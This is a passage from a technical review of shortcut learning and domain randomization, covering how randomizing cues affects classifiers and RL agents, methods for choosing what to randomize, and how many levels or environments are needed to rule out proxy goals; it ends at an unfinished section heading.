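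Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut amplified its reliance on others. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, asks a classifier to tell urban cars from country cars by body type, but the background and a second object near the car can serve as shortcuts. The training set has 4,000 images of each class, and *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) reports that each shortcut matches the class in 95% of images. If the two vary independently, the background alone is misleading in about 190 images per class, and both are misleading in only about 10, which are the images that would do most to teach the classifier to look at the car.

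Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an example from the same dataset. Just Train Twice, a method that reweights the training images, closed the accuracy gap caused by unusual backgrounds, but the gap caused by unusual objects widened to 16.4 percentage points. Even so, accuracy on the worst combination of background and object was 71%, compared with 20% after ordinary training.

Adding a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts, raises this possibility but leaves the interaction between shortcuts as an open question.

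### The margin rule

Alavi's preprint offers a mathematical account of how randomizing one cue can hurt. It considers a linear classifier choosing between two labels. One feature, the core, is what the designer wants the classifier to use, and the others are misleading cues. Each feature points to the correct label with some probability p, and for a given label the features vary independently. The salience of a feature is its log-odds:

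$$s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of zero, and more reliable features have higher saliences. With unlimited data, logistic regression, a standard linear method, learns to add these numbers up. For an example in which the core points to the correct label, the margin is

$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful cues}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading cues}}s_j$$

and the classifier is right whenever M is above zero. If the designer randomizes a cue in every training example, it becomes a coin flip, its salience falls to zero, and it drops out of the sum. The set of cues that the designer has made uninformative in this way is the coverage.

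For example, suppose the core is 85% reliable and the two cues are 90% and 80% reliable. Their saliences are 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. The table gives the margin for each choice of cues to randomize.

| Cue randomized in training | Neither cue misleads | Only the 80% cue misleads | Only the 90% cue misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.32 | +2.55 | +0.92 | −1.85 |
| The 80% cue | +3.93 | +3.93 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
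| The 90% cue | +3.12 | +0.35 | +3.12 | +0.35 |
| Both | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

With no randomization, any two of the features outweigh the third, so the classifier follows the majority. When the 90% cue misleads, the core and the 80% cue together outweigh it. Randomizing the 80% cue removes its support for the core, so the margin drops from +0.92 to −0.46 and the classifier always follows the 90% cue. Randomizing the 90% cue instead leaves the core stronger than the 80% cue, and the classifier gets every group right.

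The saliences of the other features stay the same. In this model, the 90% cue does more damage because less opposes it, not because the classifier gives it more weight. Alavi calls the cause a loss of "accidental support". Li and colleagues describe the same kind of result as amplified reliance, but a larger accuracy gap does not by itself show that a model depends more on a cue.

Two claims about partial coverage are both true in this model:

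- The worst case never gets worse. Across all combinations of misleading cues, the lowest margin rises with every cue that the designer randomizes. In the table it goes from −1.85 to −0.46 or +0.35, and then to +1.73.
- A particular case can get worse. It changes from right to wrong if the newly randomized cue had been helping and its salience was at least as large as the margin.

The worst-case guarantee does not ensure a correct classification. Randomizing only the 80% cue improves the lowest margin, but the margin is still negative, so the classifier still fails there. It also fails more often overall. If the cues mislead as often as they did in the original data, the error rate on examples where the core is right rises from 2% to 10%, because the classifier used to fail only when both cues misled and now fails whenever the 90% cue does.

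The designer doesn't always need to randomize every misleading cue. The classifier gets every combination right if the core's salience exceeds the total salience of the unrandomized cues. Randomizing the most salient cues first takes the least effort, provided the designer can find them.

### Tests on images

Alavi disclosed using AI tools to develop the theory and draft the proofs, so the numerical checks are important. In simulations of the linear model, the rule disagreed with the fitted classifiers in 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, and all of these disagreements were near-ties.

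Neural networks behaved similarly. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues, such as a coloured border or a patch in one corner, each matching the label 95% of the time. Without randomization, the networks were 99.2% accurate on ordinary test images but 0% accurate on the worst combination of misleading cues. Full coverage raised the worst result to 70.9%. When Alavi randomized a helpful cue while another cue was still misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points.

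One prediction was that further randomization would not affect accuracy on pictures in which all the misleading cues were already covered, but accuracy on them fell by 8.5 points. The networks had trouble recognizing some of the animals, and the remaining helpful cues had compensated for this.

Another test added four more cues but randomized only the original four. On pictures where only the new cues misled, average accuracy fell by 42.4 points, and none of the 15 combinations improved significantly. The networks had not learned to ignore irrelevant features in general.

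The effect was smaller with photographs of birds, where the cues were the background and a watermark:

| Cue randomized | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Randomizing either cue slightly hurt performance where the other cue was misleading, but greatly improved the worst case. Randomizing the background helped more, which fits the theory because the network's measured reliance on the background was greater.

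### From classifiers to agents

These experiments used image classifiers, and the margin rule describes linear classifiers. There are few direct tests in reinforcement learning, where some of the theory's assumptions fit poorly.

In the mazes, for example, the misleading cues were often right in every training level. The log-odds of a perfectly reliable cue are infinite, so the saliences can't be compared. Alavi has a separate result for this situation, in which salience depends on a feature's size in the input instead of its reliability. That is closer to the maze results, where colour and shape were equally reliable and agents favoured whichever was stronger for the network.

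Designers also often randomize a cue in only some levels, whereas the theory assumes they randomize it in every example. If a 90% reliable cue becomes a coin flip in half of the examples, it is still 70% reliable overall, with a salience of 0.85 instead of zero, so it keeps some of its influence, which can help or hurt. When Alavi's simulations randomized cues in only half of the training inputs, just 35% of the predicted declines occurred. If the coin is placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels, the end of the level remains a far more reliable cue than one randomized in half of the examples.

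An agent can also have more than one learned component to correct. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so randomizing a cue might change one component and leave the other relying on a different cue.

A direct test would start with a yellow line always in the same corner. Researchers would train separate groups of agents with the line's position randomized, its colour randomized, both, or neither, using many random seeds for each group. They would give every agent choices that pit position, colour and shape against each other. Comparing the groups would show whether randomizing position makes agents depend more on colour or reveals an existing dependence.

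## Choosing what to randomize when the proxies are unknown

Unlike the researchers who moved the coin, the designer of a new environment usually doesn't know which cue to randomize. The training data can't show this when two features always occur together, like the colour and shape of the yellow line. Alavi makes the same point about classifiers, where two causal models can fit the training data equally well but predict that different features will stay reliable.

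The designer has to supply the missing information by choosing which factors to randomize. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes domain randomization as a way for users to encode what they know about how training is likely to differ from later use. Several methods reduce how much the designer must know, but all of them still require some knowledge.

### Varying everything that should not matter

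One option is to randomize every factor that is irrelevant to the goal, even if nobody suspects it of being a cue. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea in robotics to Jakobi's 1997 claim that controllers which work reliably in a noisy simulation will work in reality, however inaccurate the simulation is.

Randomizing more factors makes learning harder. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few factors chosen from prior knowledge, partly because the computation needed to evaluate a policy across all combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Just three settings for each of 17 factors give about 129 million combinations. They also warn that learning fails if the noise is too strong.

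In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained policies for a robot arm that had to push an unevenly weighted box to a target. They randomized 17 physical factors, including the box's mass and the friction in the arm's joints. When they used the full range of every factor from the start, none of the ten policies learned anything useful. Less extreme randomization can still make policies overly cautious, because a single policy has to cope with every variant.

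Even this approach covers only the factors that the simulator lets the designer change, which in CoinRun did not include the coin's position.

### Searching for useful settings

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, keep the ranges fixed but train more often on settings that change the agent's behaviour. The designer supplies the factors, their ranges and a reference environment, usually the simulator's default. Training then repeats these steps:

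1. A group of sampling policies proposes settings for the factors.
2. The agent runs in the proposed environments and in the reference environment.
3. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the two kinds of run apart. The sampling policies earn more reward for settings that make this easy.
4. The agent trains on its runs in the proposed environments.

In a game about landing a spacecraft, Mehta and colleagues varied the engine's strength from 8 to 20. Agents trained on strengths sampled uniformly from that range failed with weak engines, while the active method did almost as well as training on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. On a small real robot arm, the active method matched or beat uniform sampling and gave more consistent results.

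The search can fail if the designer's range is too wide. In the first version of the landing experiment, the range started at 6, but landing was almost impossible below about 8. The search concentrated on those settings, and the agents learned degenerate policies. Mehta and colleagues noticed the uneven sampling and raised the lower limit. They count this as an advantage of the method, since the sampling pattern reveals a bad range before anyone tries the policy on a robot.

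Changed behaviour may be a poor guide to which factors to randomize against proxy goals. An agent that ignores the coin runs right wherever the coin is, so a search for changed behaviour might miss the factor whose randomization would correct the agent. The discriminator in this method also receives the states as input, so it could detect a moved coin, but it could detect an irrelevant visible change just as easily. Choosing levels by regret, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, avoids this problem because an agent that runs past the coin loses reward.

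Tiboni and colleagues instead make the distribution as wide as the agent's performance allows. If ν is the distribution of factor settings, their method, DORAEMON, aims for

$$\max_{\nu}\;H(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{success}\mid\nu)\ge q$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and q is a required success rate, which they set to 50%. The distribution starts narrow. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm reweights the results to estimate how often the agent would succeed under a slightly wider distribution, so it needs no extra test runs. If the success rate has dropped below q, it moves back towards easier settings. Automatic domain randomization, from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), also widens its ranges during training, but tests one factor at a time at the edge of its range.

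These are the results for the box-pushing task:

| Training method | Success in simulation, full range | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30.5% | 26.7% |
| LSDR, which adapts the distribution to suit a preset range | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60.0% |

The benefit of widening gradually is clear. DORAEMON's lead over LSDR on the real robot is less certain, because it succeeded 18 times to LSDR's 14, in 30 trials each. DORAEMON also had trouble with impossible settings. In two of six simulated benchmark tasks, performance declined later in training, so Tiboni and colleagues kept the best policy found.

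The required success rate could itself protect a proxy goal. Suppose the cheese starts in the corner and the algorithm gradually widens its position. A mouse that heads for the corner fails in most of the new mazes, which stops the distribution from widening further. If the mouse fails in a fraction L of distinguishing levels and succeeds everywhere else, the distinguishing share can be at most

$$\alpha\le\frac{1-q}{L}$$

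With L at 0.9, a required success rate of 50% allows a share of up to 56%, well above the roughly 10% that Cheese in the Corner needed. A required rate of 95% allows less than 6%, which would have been too little. This rough calculation suggests that a designer worried about proxy goals should not require near-perfect performance before adding variety.

### Asking a language model

A language model can supply some of the prior knowledge. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to choose factors and ranges for a four-legged robot that had to run forward at 2 metres per second. GPT-4 first wrote a reward function, with instructions to consider safety, and the researchers trained an initial policy on it. They then changed one physical factor at a time in simulation and recorded the lowest and highest values at which this policy still succeeded. GPT-4 then proposed 16 randomization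 schemes within these limits, each with its own factors and ranges.

Its choices reflected some understanding of the task. For instance, it kept the bounciness of surfaces in the lower half of the allowed range because the robot did not need to bounce. On a real 5-metre track, the resulting policies ran faster than the alternatives:

| Randomization scheme, all with the same reward function | Average speed (m/s) |
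|---|---|
| GPT-4's schemes, best of 16 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4's schemes, average | 1.66 |
| The full range within the tested limits | 1.43 |
| A scheme designed by people | 1.35 |
| No randomization | 1.21 |
| Random ranges within the tested limits | 0.98 |
| GPT-4's schemes without the tested limits | 0.09 |

The last row shows how much the results depended on the simulation tests. Without those limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers counted their speed as zero. Using the full range within the limits also worked less well, because the robot learned to push too hard when trained with extreme friction values.

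The limits may be too narrow to correct a proxy goal, since they come from settings in which the initial policy already succeeds. A policy that pursues a proxy fails in the levels that would correct it, so limits set this way could exclude those levels. This problem did not arise for the robot, because its task was always to run forward and all 13 factors offered to GPT-4 were physical, such as friction and motor strength.

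### Choosing among schemes without robot trials

Ma and colleagues had no good way to choose among their 16 policies in simulation. Each policy had trained on its own distribution, so their training scores were not comparable, and the researchers tested all 16 on the robot. Testing on a robot can be slow. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021), testing one grasping policy took more than an hour of robot time.

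One proposal is to rank policies by combining two scores. The first is the policy's performance in a common set of simulated environments held out from training. The second measures how familiar photographs of the real scene are to the policy's network. It comes from fitting a statistical model to the network's internal activations during simulation, then calculating how likely the activations from the photographs are under that model. Both scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied, so a policy has to do well on both to rank highly.

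To test the ranking, they trained 60 policies with 20 visual randomization schemes and ran every policy on the robot. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. They tried 225 versions of the combined score, and in 87% of cases it predicted the real ranking better than simulation performance alone. Computing the score required only 64 to 704 photographs, and the same ones could be reused for every policy.

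Randomizing the simulated tests provided much of the benefit without photographs. Adding the familiarity score improved the rank correlation by 53% on average when the tests had no randomization, but by only 5% when they were heavily randomized. The evidence also comes from a single task, picking up a cube, and the changes were mainly in appearance.

Neither score identifies the policy's goal. If the cube never moved in simulation, a policy that reached for a fixed place could do well on both.

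### Testing a trained model with edits

Another approach is to train a model first and then find out which cues it uses. Alavi developed a procedure for this called PEEL, short for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn, and tested it mostly on image classifiers:

1. **Propose** kinds of edit that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. **Edit** the images, and use an automatic validator to reject edits that seem to change the object itself.
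3. **Evaluate** how far each kind of edit shifts the model's output, compared with edits already known to be irrelevant. Inspect a sample of the influential edits, and discard any kind that too often changes the object.
4. **Learn** by retraining on the edited images, with a penalty for giving different predictions before and after an edit. Repeat until no proposed edit has an unusual effect.

PEEL's test measures how strongly the model favours an answer, not just whether the answer changes, which matters when several cues point to the same answer. In an experiment with eight misleading cues, randomizing one rarely changed the answer because the other seven still pointed to it. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, whereas PEEL's test found all eight.

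Someone still has to propose the right edits. In a variant of PEEL, a vision-language model describes the images that the classifier gets wrong or finds difficult, and those it gets right most confidently. A language model then uses the differences between the two sets of descriptions to form hypotheses about what the classifier relies on, such as a "lush, tropical background". The procedure tests each hypothesis by editing images, either with the tools that built the benchmark, which make exact edits, or with an image generator.

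The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of object and misleading cue. The last column shows the best result from three established methods that, unlike PEEL, use labels for which cues are present.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | PEEL variant, exact edits | PEEL variant, generated edits | Best method with cue labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with background and watermark cues | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
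| Birds, with a background cue | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| Hair colour, with gender as a cue | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

The results with exact edits are impressive, but they overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the language model only had to choose among the benchmark's own tools. Inventing an edit for an unknown cue is much harder. Generated edits are closer to what a designer would have in practice, and they helped on five of the six benchmarks, though less than exact edits did. They rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

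A similar test for agents might change one factor in a recorded situation and measure how much the agent's choice of action changes. This test would probably reveal a preference for yellow. It might miss an agent that always moves right, because few edits to the image would affect its actions. A designer would also need to check that changes to the goal, such as moving the coin, affect what the agent does.

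### Edits that change the goal

The more kinds of edit a designer accepts, the greater the risk that one of them changes the goal without changing the label. Alavi calls this a false accept. For example, an edit might replace a waterbird with a landbird but keep the label "waterbird".

When a simulator calculates reward from the underlying state, moving the cheese does not cause this error, because the reward moves with it. The error can still occur when a change does not update the reward, as when a designer who wants yellow objects recolours the images at random. Reusing human ratings after editing what the raters saw carries the same risk.

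A single false accept in otherwise clean training data can make a classifier rely on a proxy. Suppose the designer has randomized the background but overlooked a watermark that always matches the label. The falsely accepted image shows a landbird with the waterbird watermark and the label "waterbird". To fit this image, a classifier that ignores the background has to rely on the watermark rather than the bird. It will then misclassify every landbird with that watermark.

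Alavi proves that a linear classifier trained for long enough on such data stops using the bird altogether if an overlooked cue is right in every genuine training example and the randomized cues in a genuine edit have the opposite values to those in the false accept. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one false accept reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. Penalizing large weights made the classifier more tolerant of false accepts, and in theory one genuine example with a misleading watermark is enough to make it use the bird again.

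Noisy data are more forgiving. If the core feature is right with probability p and a fraction δ of the edits are false accepts, the feature's apparent reliability falls to

$$p_\delta=p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$$

In the earlier example, the core is 85% reliable and the cues are 90% and 80% reliable. If the designer randomizes only the 90% cue, the core has to stay more reliable than the 80% cue, so the classifier tolerates false accepts in up to about 7% of edits. Randomizing both cues raises that limit to just under 50%.

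The bird photographs followed the same broad pattern. When only the background was randomized, a false-accept rate of 5% cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that the classifier would tolerate a rate of 10%, and lowered the figure to 3% after accounting for the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. Without the step of inspecting edits, PEEL accepted edits that swapped the birds, and its accuracy on the worst group fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

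### Cues created by the agent's habits

An agent that always behaves in the same way can create cues that are not in the level generator. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts it with earlier work on imitation learning, in which the agent does not help create the misleading correlation.

In one small maze, a green or purple signal, visible only at the start, indicates which of two goals earns +1. The other earns −1. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to, because its position indicates the correct goal. The signal already varies randomly between episodes, so more levels from the same generator would not break the link between position and the correct goal.

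Suau and colleagues tested the agents with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO often went to the wrong goal. Their test scores had risen early in training, then fallen as they settled into fixed routes. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, kept choosing the correct goal when they stored 100,000 steps. When they stored only the latest 10,000, their performance declined too, because nearly all of those steps came from the same routes.

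Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones solved the problem in this maze, but random actions weren't enough in another. There, the agent had to pick up a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end, with nothing to show whether it had the key. It learned to assume that it had the key whenever it was near the door, so it failed when it started an episode there without the key. Random actions probably helped little because an agent that always starts beside the key will seldom reach the door without it. Starting some training episodes near the door without the key would expose the agent to that situation, but the designer would first have to realize that the starting position mattered.

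## How the diversity needed grows with the number of correlated features

A designer who doesn't know which cues matter may randomize many of them. Suppose each maze ends in a left door and a right door, with cheese visible behind one. Twenty other things, such as a lamp, a plant and a painted arrow, are normally on the same side as the cheese. Each is a cue with two possible values, left or right.

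The "diversity" of the training mazes could then mean any of these:

- the number of randomized levels, which are mazes where every cue lands on a random side
- the number of training environments, which in this branch of theory are sources of data with different statistical patterns (if the lamp marks the correct door in 90% of one batch of mazes and 60% of another, the batches are two environments, however many mazes each contains)
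- the number of factors varied, which is how many of the 20 cues the designer allows to move

A million mazes with the lamp always beside the cheese are still one environment, and they contain no evidence against following the lamp. Simulations in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) show a similar effect when the task is to find the features whose relationship with an outcome stays the same in every environment. When there was one such feature and the only two environments were identical, the method did poorly regardless of sample size, though more samples did help when there were two or three such features.

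### Counting randomized levels

In a randomized maze, each cue still has a 50% chance of landing beside the cheese. The chance that a particular cue does so in all of m randomized mazes is 2⁻ᵐ. With k cues, the chance that at least one of them has never been wrong is at most k × 2⁻ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the designer needs

$$m\ge\log_2\frac{k}{\delta}$$

For 20 cues and a δ of 1%, that is 11 randomized mazes. Doubling the number of cues adds only one more maze.

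An agent could also follow a rule that combines cues, such as a parity rule of the form "go left if an odd number of these cues are on the left". Twenty cues give about 1.05 million parity rules, one for each non-empty set of cues. Each rule is right half the time in randomized mazes, so with 27 mazes there is a 99% chance that every rule fails at least once.

Other rules are much harder to exclude. The rule "go to the cheese unless the cues are in this exact arrangement" fails only in a maze with that arrangement. To exclude every rule like this, the designer has to show the agent all 2²⁰ arrangements, which takes at least 1.05 million mazes. If the cues are placed at random, some arrangements repeat before others appear, so covering them all would take about 15 million mazes on average.

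If only 2% of the training levels are randomized, the totals are 50 times as large:

| Aim | Randomized levels | Total levels at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict every single cue (99% chance) | 11 | About 550 |
| Contradict every parity of cues (99% chance) | 27 | About 1,350 |
| Show every combination of cues | At least 1.05 million | At least 52 million |

These totals assume that exactly 2% of levels are randomized. If each level instead has its own 2% chance of being randomized, the number of randomized levels varies between runs, and the 550 rises to about 750.

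Cues with more possible values are easier to contradict. If a maze has 127 open squares, one randomly placed piece of cheese has a 99% chance of landing outside the corner. The counts assume that the generator can separate each cue from the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a designer without any levels that separate them may need a different approach.

### Why an agent can keep a cue that the levels contradict

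The counts are far smaller than the number of levels agents needed in practice. Some CoinRun agents still ran past the coin after training with about 2,000 randomized levels, and about 16,000 distinguishing levels were too few in Cheese in the Corner.

In the counting argument, one failure is enough to eliminate a rule, but in training a rare failure barely lowers the average reward. If 2% of mazes are randomized, an agent that follows the lamp loses only 1% of the possible reward, because the lamp is still beside the cheese in half of the randomized mazes.

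An agent can also memorize the exceptions to a correlation. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues explain this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. They model each example as an animal feature, a background feature and random details unique to that example. In their demonstration, the background matched the animal in 90% of training examples, and they scaled it up so that the classifier learned it first.

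The classifier went on to learn the animal feature when the unique details were absent, because nothing else could correct its remaining errors. When they were present, it memorized the exceptions instead. This removed the training errors that would have driven it to learn the animal feature, so it classified new examples by their background. Bayat and colleagues prove that this happens to a linear classifier when there are many examples, enough unique details to tell them apart, and a very weak penalty on large weights. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons is critical to such memorization in neural networks.

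A mouse that trains repeatedly on the same 11 randomized mazes could likewise memorize them and follow the lamp everywhere else. Generating new mazes throughout training should prevent the memorization, but following the lamp would still reduce the mouse's average reward only slightly.

### Varying cues together or one at a time

Randomizing all the cues at once is cheap because every maze tests every cue. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, studied a harder version of this problem, which is to discover all the causal relations among N variables. In each experiment, a researcher randomizes some of the variables and observes the rest. What this reveals about a pair of variables depends on how many of the two the researcher randomizes:

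- Randomizing one of them shows whether it influences the other.
- Randomizing neither shows whether they are directly connected, but not necessarily in which direction.
- Randomizing both reveals nothing about how they affect each other.

A researcher who randomizes one of N variables at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case. One who can randomize any number together needs only about log₂N + 1, by randomizing a different half each time. For 20 cues and the reward, that is 5 experiments instead of 20. The result assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the researcher sees. It also assumes enough data to settle every statistical question, so each experiment may take many levels.

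The maze designer has an easier problem, because only the effect of each cue on the reward matters. A single experiment that randomizes all 20 cues tests all 20 effects. The designer doesn't need to know about the 190 possible relations between pairs of cues, which this experiment doesn't reveal.

Varying one cue at a time would take 11 mazes per cue, or 220 in total, for the same 99% chance of contradicting every cue at least once. It would also never correct a mouse that uses the side with more cues as its proxy. When only the lamp is on the wrong side, the other 19 cues are still beside the cheese, so this mouse succeeds, as it does in every maze with one misplaced cue. If the generator places all 20 cues independently, the same mouse does no better than chance.

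Joint randomization needs few levels, but it is not always easy to learn from. The physical changes in Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing task alter what the agent has to do, whereas moving a lamp hardly changes what the mouse has to do.

### Factors that interact and goals with several parts

More levels are needed when factors interact, as friction and gravity might in the simulator that Kirk and colleagues imagined. With k two-valued factors drawn at random, the chance of missing some combination of r factors after m levels is at most

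$$\binom{k}{r}\,2^r\,(1-2^{-r})^m$$

For 20 factors, about 40 levels give a 99% chance of showing every combination of every pair, and about 100 give the same chance for every group of three. The number of levels needed rises slowly while the group size r is small, but reaches the millions when they must show every combination of all 20 factors.

The goal can also combine several features. Suppose the designer wants the agent to seek yellow lines. Seeking anything yellow and seeking any line are both proxy goals, so training has to include objects that have only one of the two features, such as a yellow gem and a red line. If each maze contains a yellow line and one other object with random features, each of these two kinds of object appears in a quarter of mazes. Nineteen mazes are enough for a 99% chance of seeing both.

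A goal with ten required features has ten kinds of near miss, each lacking a different feature. If each feature has two equally likely values, a random object is a particular near miss only once in 1,024 mazes, so seeing all ten would take about 7,000 mazes. A designer who knows the features could build all ten near misses in ten mazes. Random generation therefore works well for contradicting many separate cues but is inefficient for teaching a detailed goal.

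Some combinations of features give the agent no partial success to build on. If the left door is correct whenever the lamp and the plant are on the same side, and both positions are randomized, neither object predicts the reward by itself. The agent then can't rely on a single object, but it has to discover the relationship between the two all at once.

Varying the goal can have a different effect from varying the features that accompany it. Brown and Young found that agents trained on goals with a wider range of features pursued more goals.

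### Environments where the cues remain useful

A designer with a simulator can make a cue completely uninformative. Researchers who train classifiers on existing data usually can't, so they compare environments in which the cues' reliability varies. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed one such method, IRM, which looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment.

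*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments this needs in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. Some features have the same relationship with the label everywhere. The other d features are misleading, and in environment e they follow a normal distribution with mean yμₑ and variance σₑ². The learner sees a linear mixture of all the features, knows which environment each example comes from and has unlimited examples.

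Except in degenerate cases, the best IRM solution ignores the d misleading features if there are more than d environments. If there are d or fewer environments and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, the best solution relies on misleading features. With 20 misleading features, at least 21 environments are therefore needed for IRM to ignore them.

The reason is that misleading features can combine into something that looks stable. A learner can give them weights p, and the combination passes IRM's test if

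$$p\cdot\mu_e=c\,\sigma_e^2\quad\text{in every environment } e$$

for some constant c. Each environment adds one equation, and there are d weights to choose, so a solution exists until the equations outnumber the weights. For example, suppose the lamp predicts the correct door only in one environment and the plant only in another, equally strongly. Their sum is then equally useful in both environments. A third environment where neither predicts anything would expose it. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes simulations with two features where two environments left two possible answers and a third environment left one.

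Placing every cue at random creates an environment with μₑ = 0, where the misleading features carry no information about the label. A model trained in the ordinary way on enough data from that environment alone would learn to ignore them. The requirement for 21 environments applies when every environment leaves some of the misleading features informative. A designer who can fully randomize the cues avoids this requirement, but mixing the randomized levels into a much larger number of ordinary ones makes the cues useful again on average.

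The number of environments needed also depends on the learning method. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, studied a similar linear model in which the variances and correlations of the misleading features change randomly between environments. Their method takes a small group of environments and keeps as many feature dimensions as possible, provided their variances and correlations match across the group. It then repeats this on the remaining dimensions with a new group. Each round removes about half of the misleading dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d.

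Under the same assumptions, both IRM and ordinary training, which minimizes the average error, can still fail with d or fewer environments. Chen and colleagues give cases where any linear classifier that is accurate enough in training is wrong at least half the time once the misleading correlations reverse. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, 2023) describes a method that needs only a constant number of environments because it uses variances and correlations, while a version that uses only averages needs d + 1.

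Domain randomization also optimizes an average, so a designer who uses it shouldn't count on the logarithmic result.

All these guarantees are for linear models. If the observations are a nonlinear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can look almost perfect under IRM and still rely on misleading features in environments far from the training ones. To rule this out, the training environments have to roughly cover the range of possible environments. The result shows that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments.

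A few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure diversity by γ, the largest difference between environments in the average value of a misleading feature. In a linear model where the environments differ in every misleading direction, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts that number to a quarter. In their synthetic tests, increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features that the method found from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many samples raised the share from 70% to 100%.

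Even when the data contain enough information, finding the stable features can take too much computation. On some of these synthetic problems, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as an exhaustive search. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can succeed on certain problems if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

### What an agent must know to cope with every change

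Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with many changes to the world. In their model, the agent observes part of the world and makes one decision. Its reward depends on the decision and the state of the world, but the decision doesn't change the world. They assume that the reward function is known and that some changes to the world require a different decision.

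The agent has to do well after any "local intervention", which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as moving an object by a fixed distance. It also has to do well under random mixtures of these interventions, and it knows which mixture applies.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always decides optimally, its decisions alone are almost always enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the reward. The model includes which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may leave out weak causal links.

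The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose intervention A makes the left door better by an amount a, and intervention B makes the right door better by an amount b. If A occurs with probability q and B occurs otherwise, an optimal agent switches doors at

$$q^*=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

The switching point gives the ratio of a to b. Repeating this with many mixtures provides enough information to work out the causal model. In 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, reconstructions were more accurate when agents were closer to optimal.

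The theorem requires an agent to make good decisions under every mixture of interventions on every variable, but it doesn't specify how many environments the agent should train in. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. Richens and Everitt also point out that training in many environments gives an agent a reason to learn the causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

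The original theorem doesn't cover mazes, because a mouse's moves change its position. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a 2025 extension to sequences of decisions.

A causal model doesn't determine an agent's goal, either. Richens and Everitt prove that the same model is enough to work out the best policy for any reward that depends on the variables in it. An agent could use an accurate model of the maze to find the cheese, or to find the lamp wherever the designer moves it.

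## Randomized simulators for robots in the real world

Roboticists train policies in simulators because real robots learn slowly and break. Unlike the designer of a maze game, who controls both the training levels and the test levels, roboticists control only the training. Their policies have to work in a world that differs from the simulator in ways nobody has fully listed. Roboticists have used randomization since the 1990s to stop policies from relying on things that are true only in the simulator.

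### Why simulators mislead

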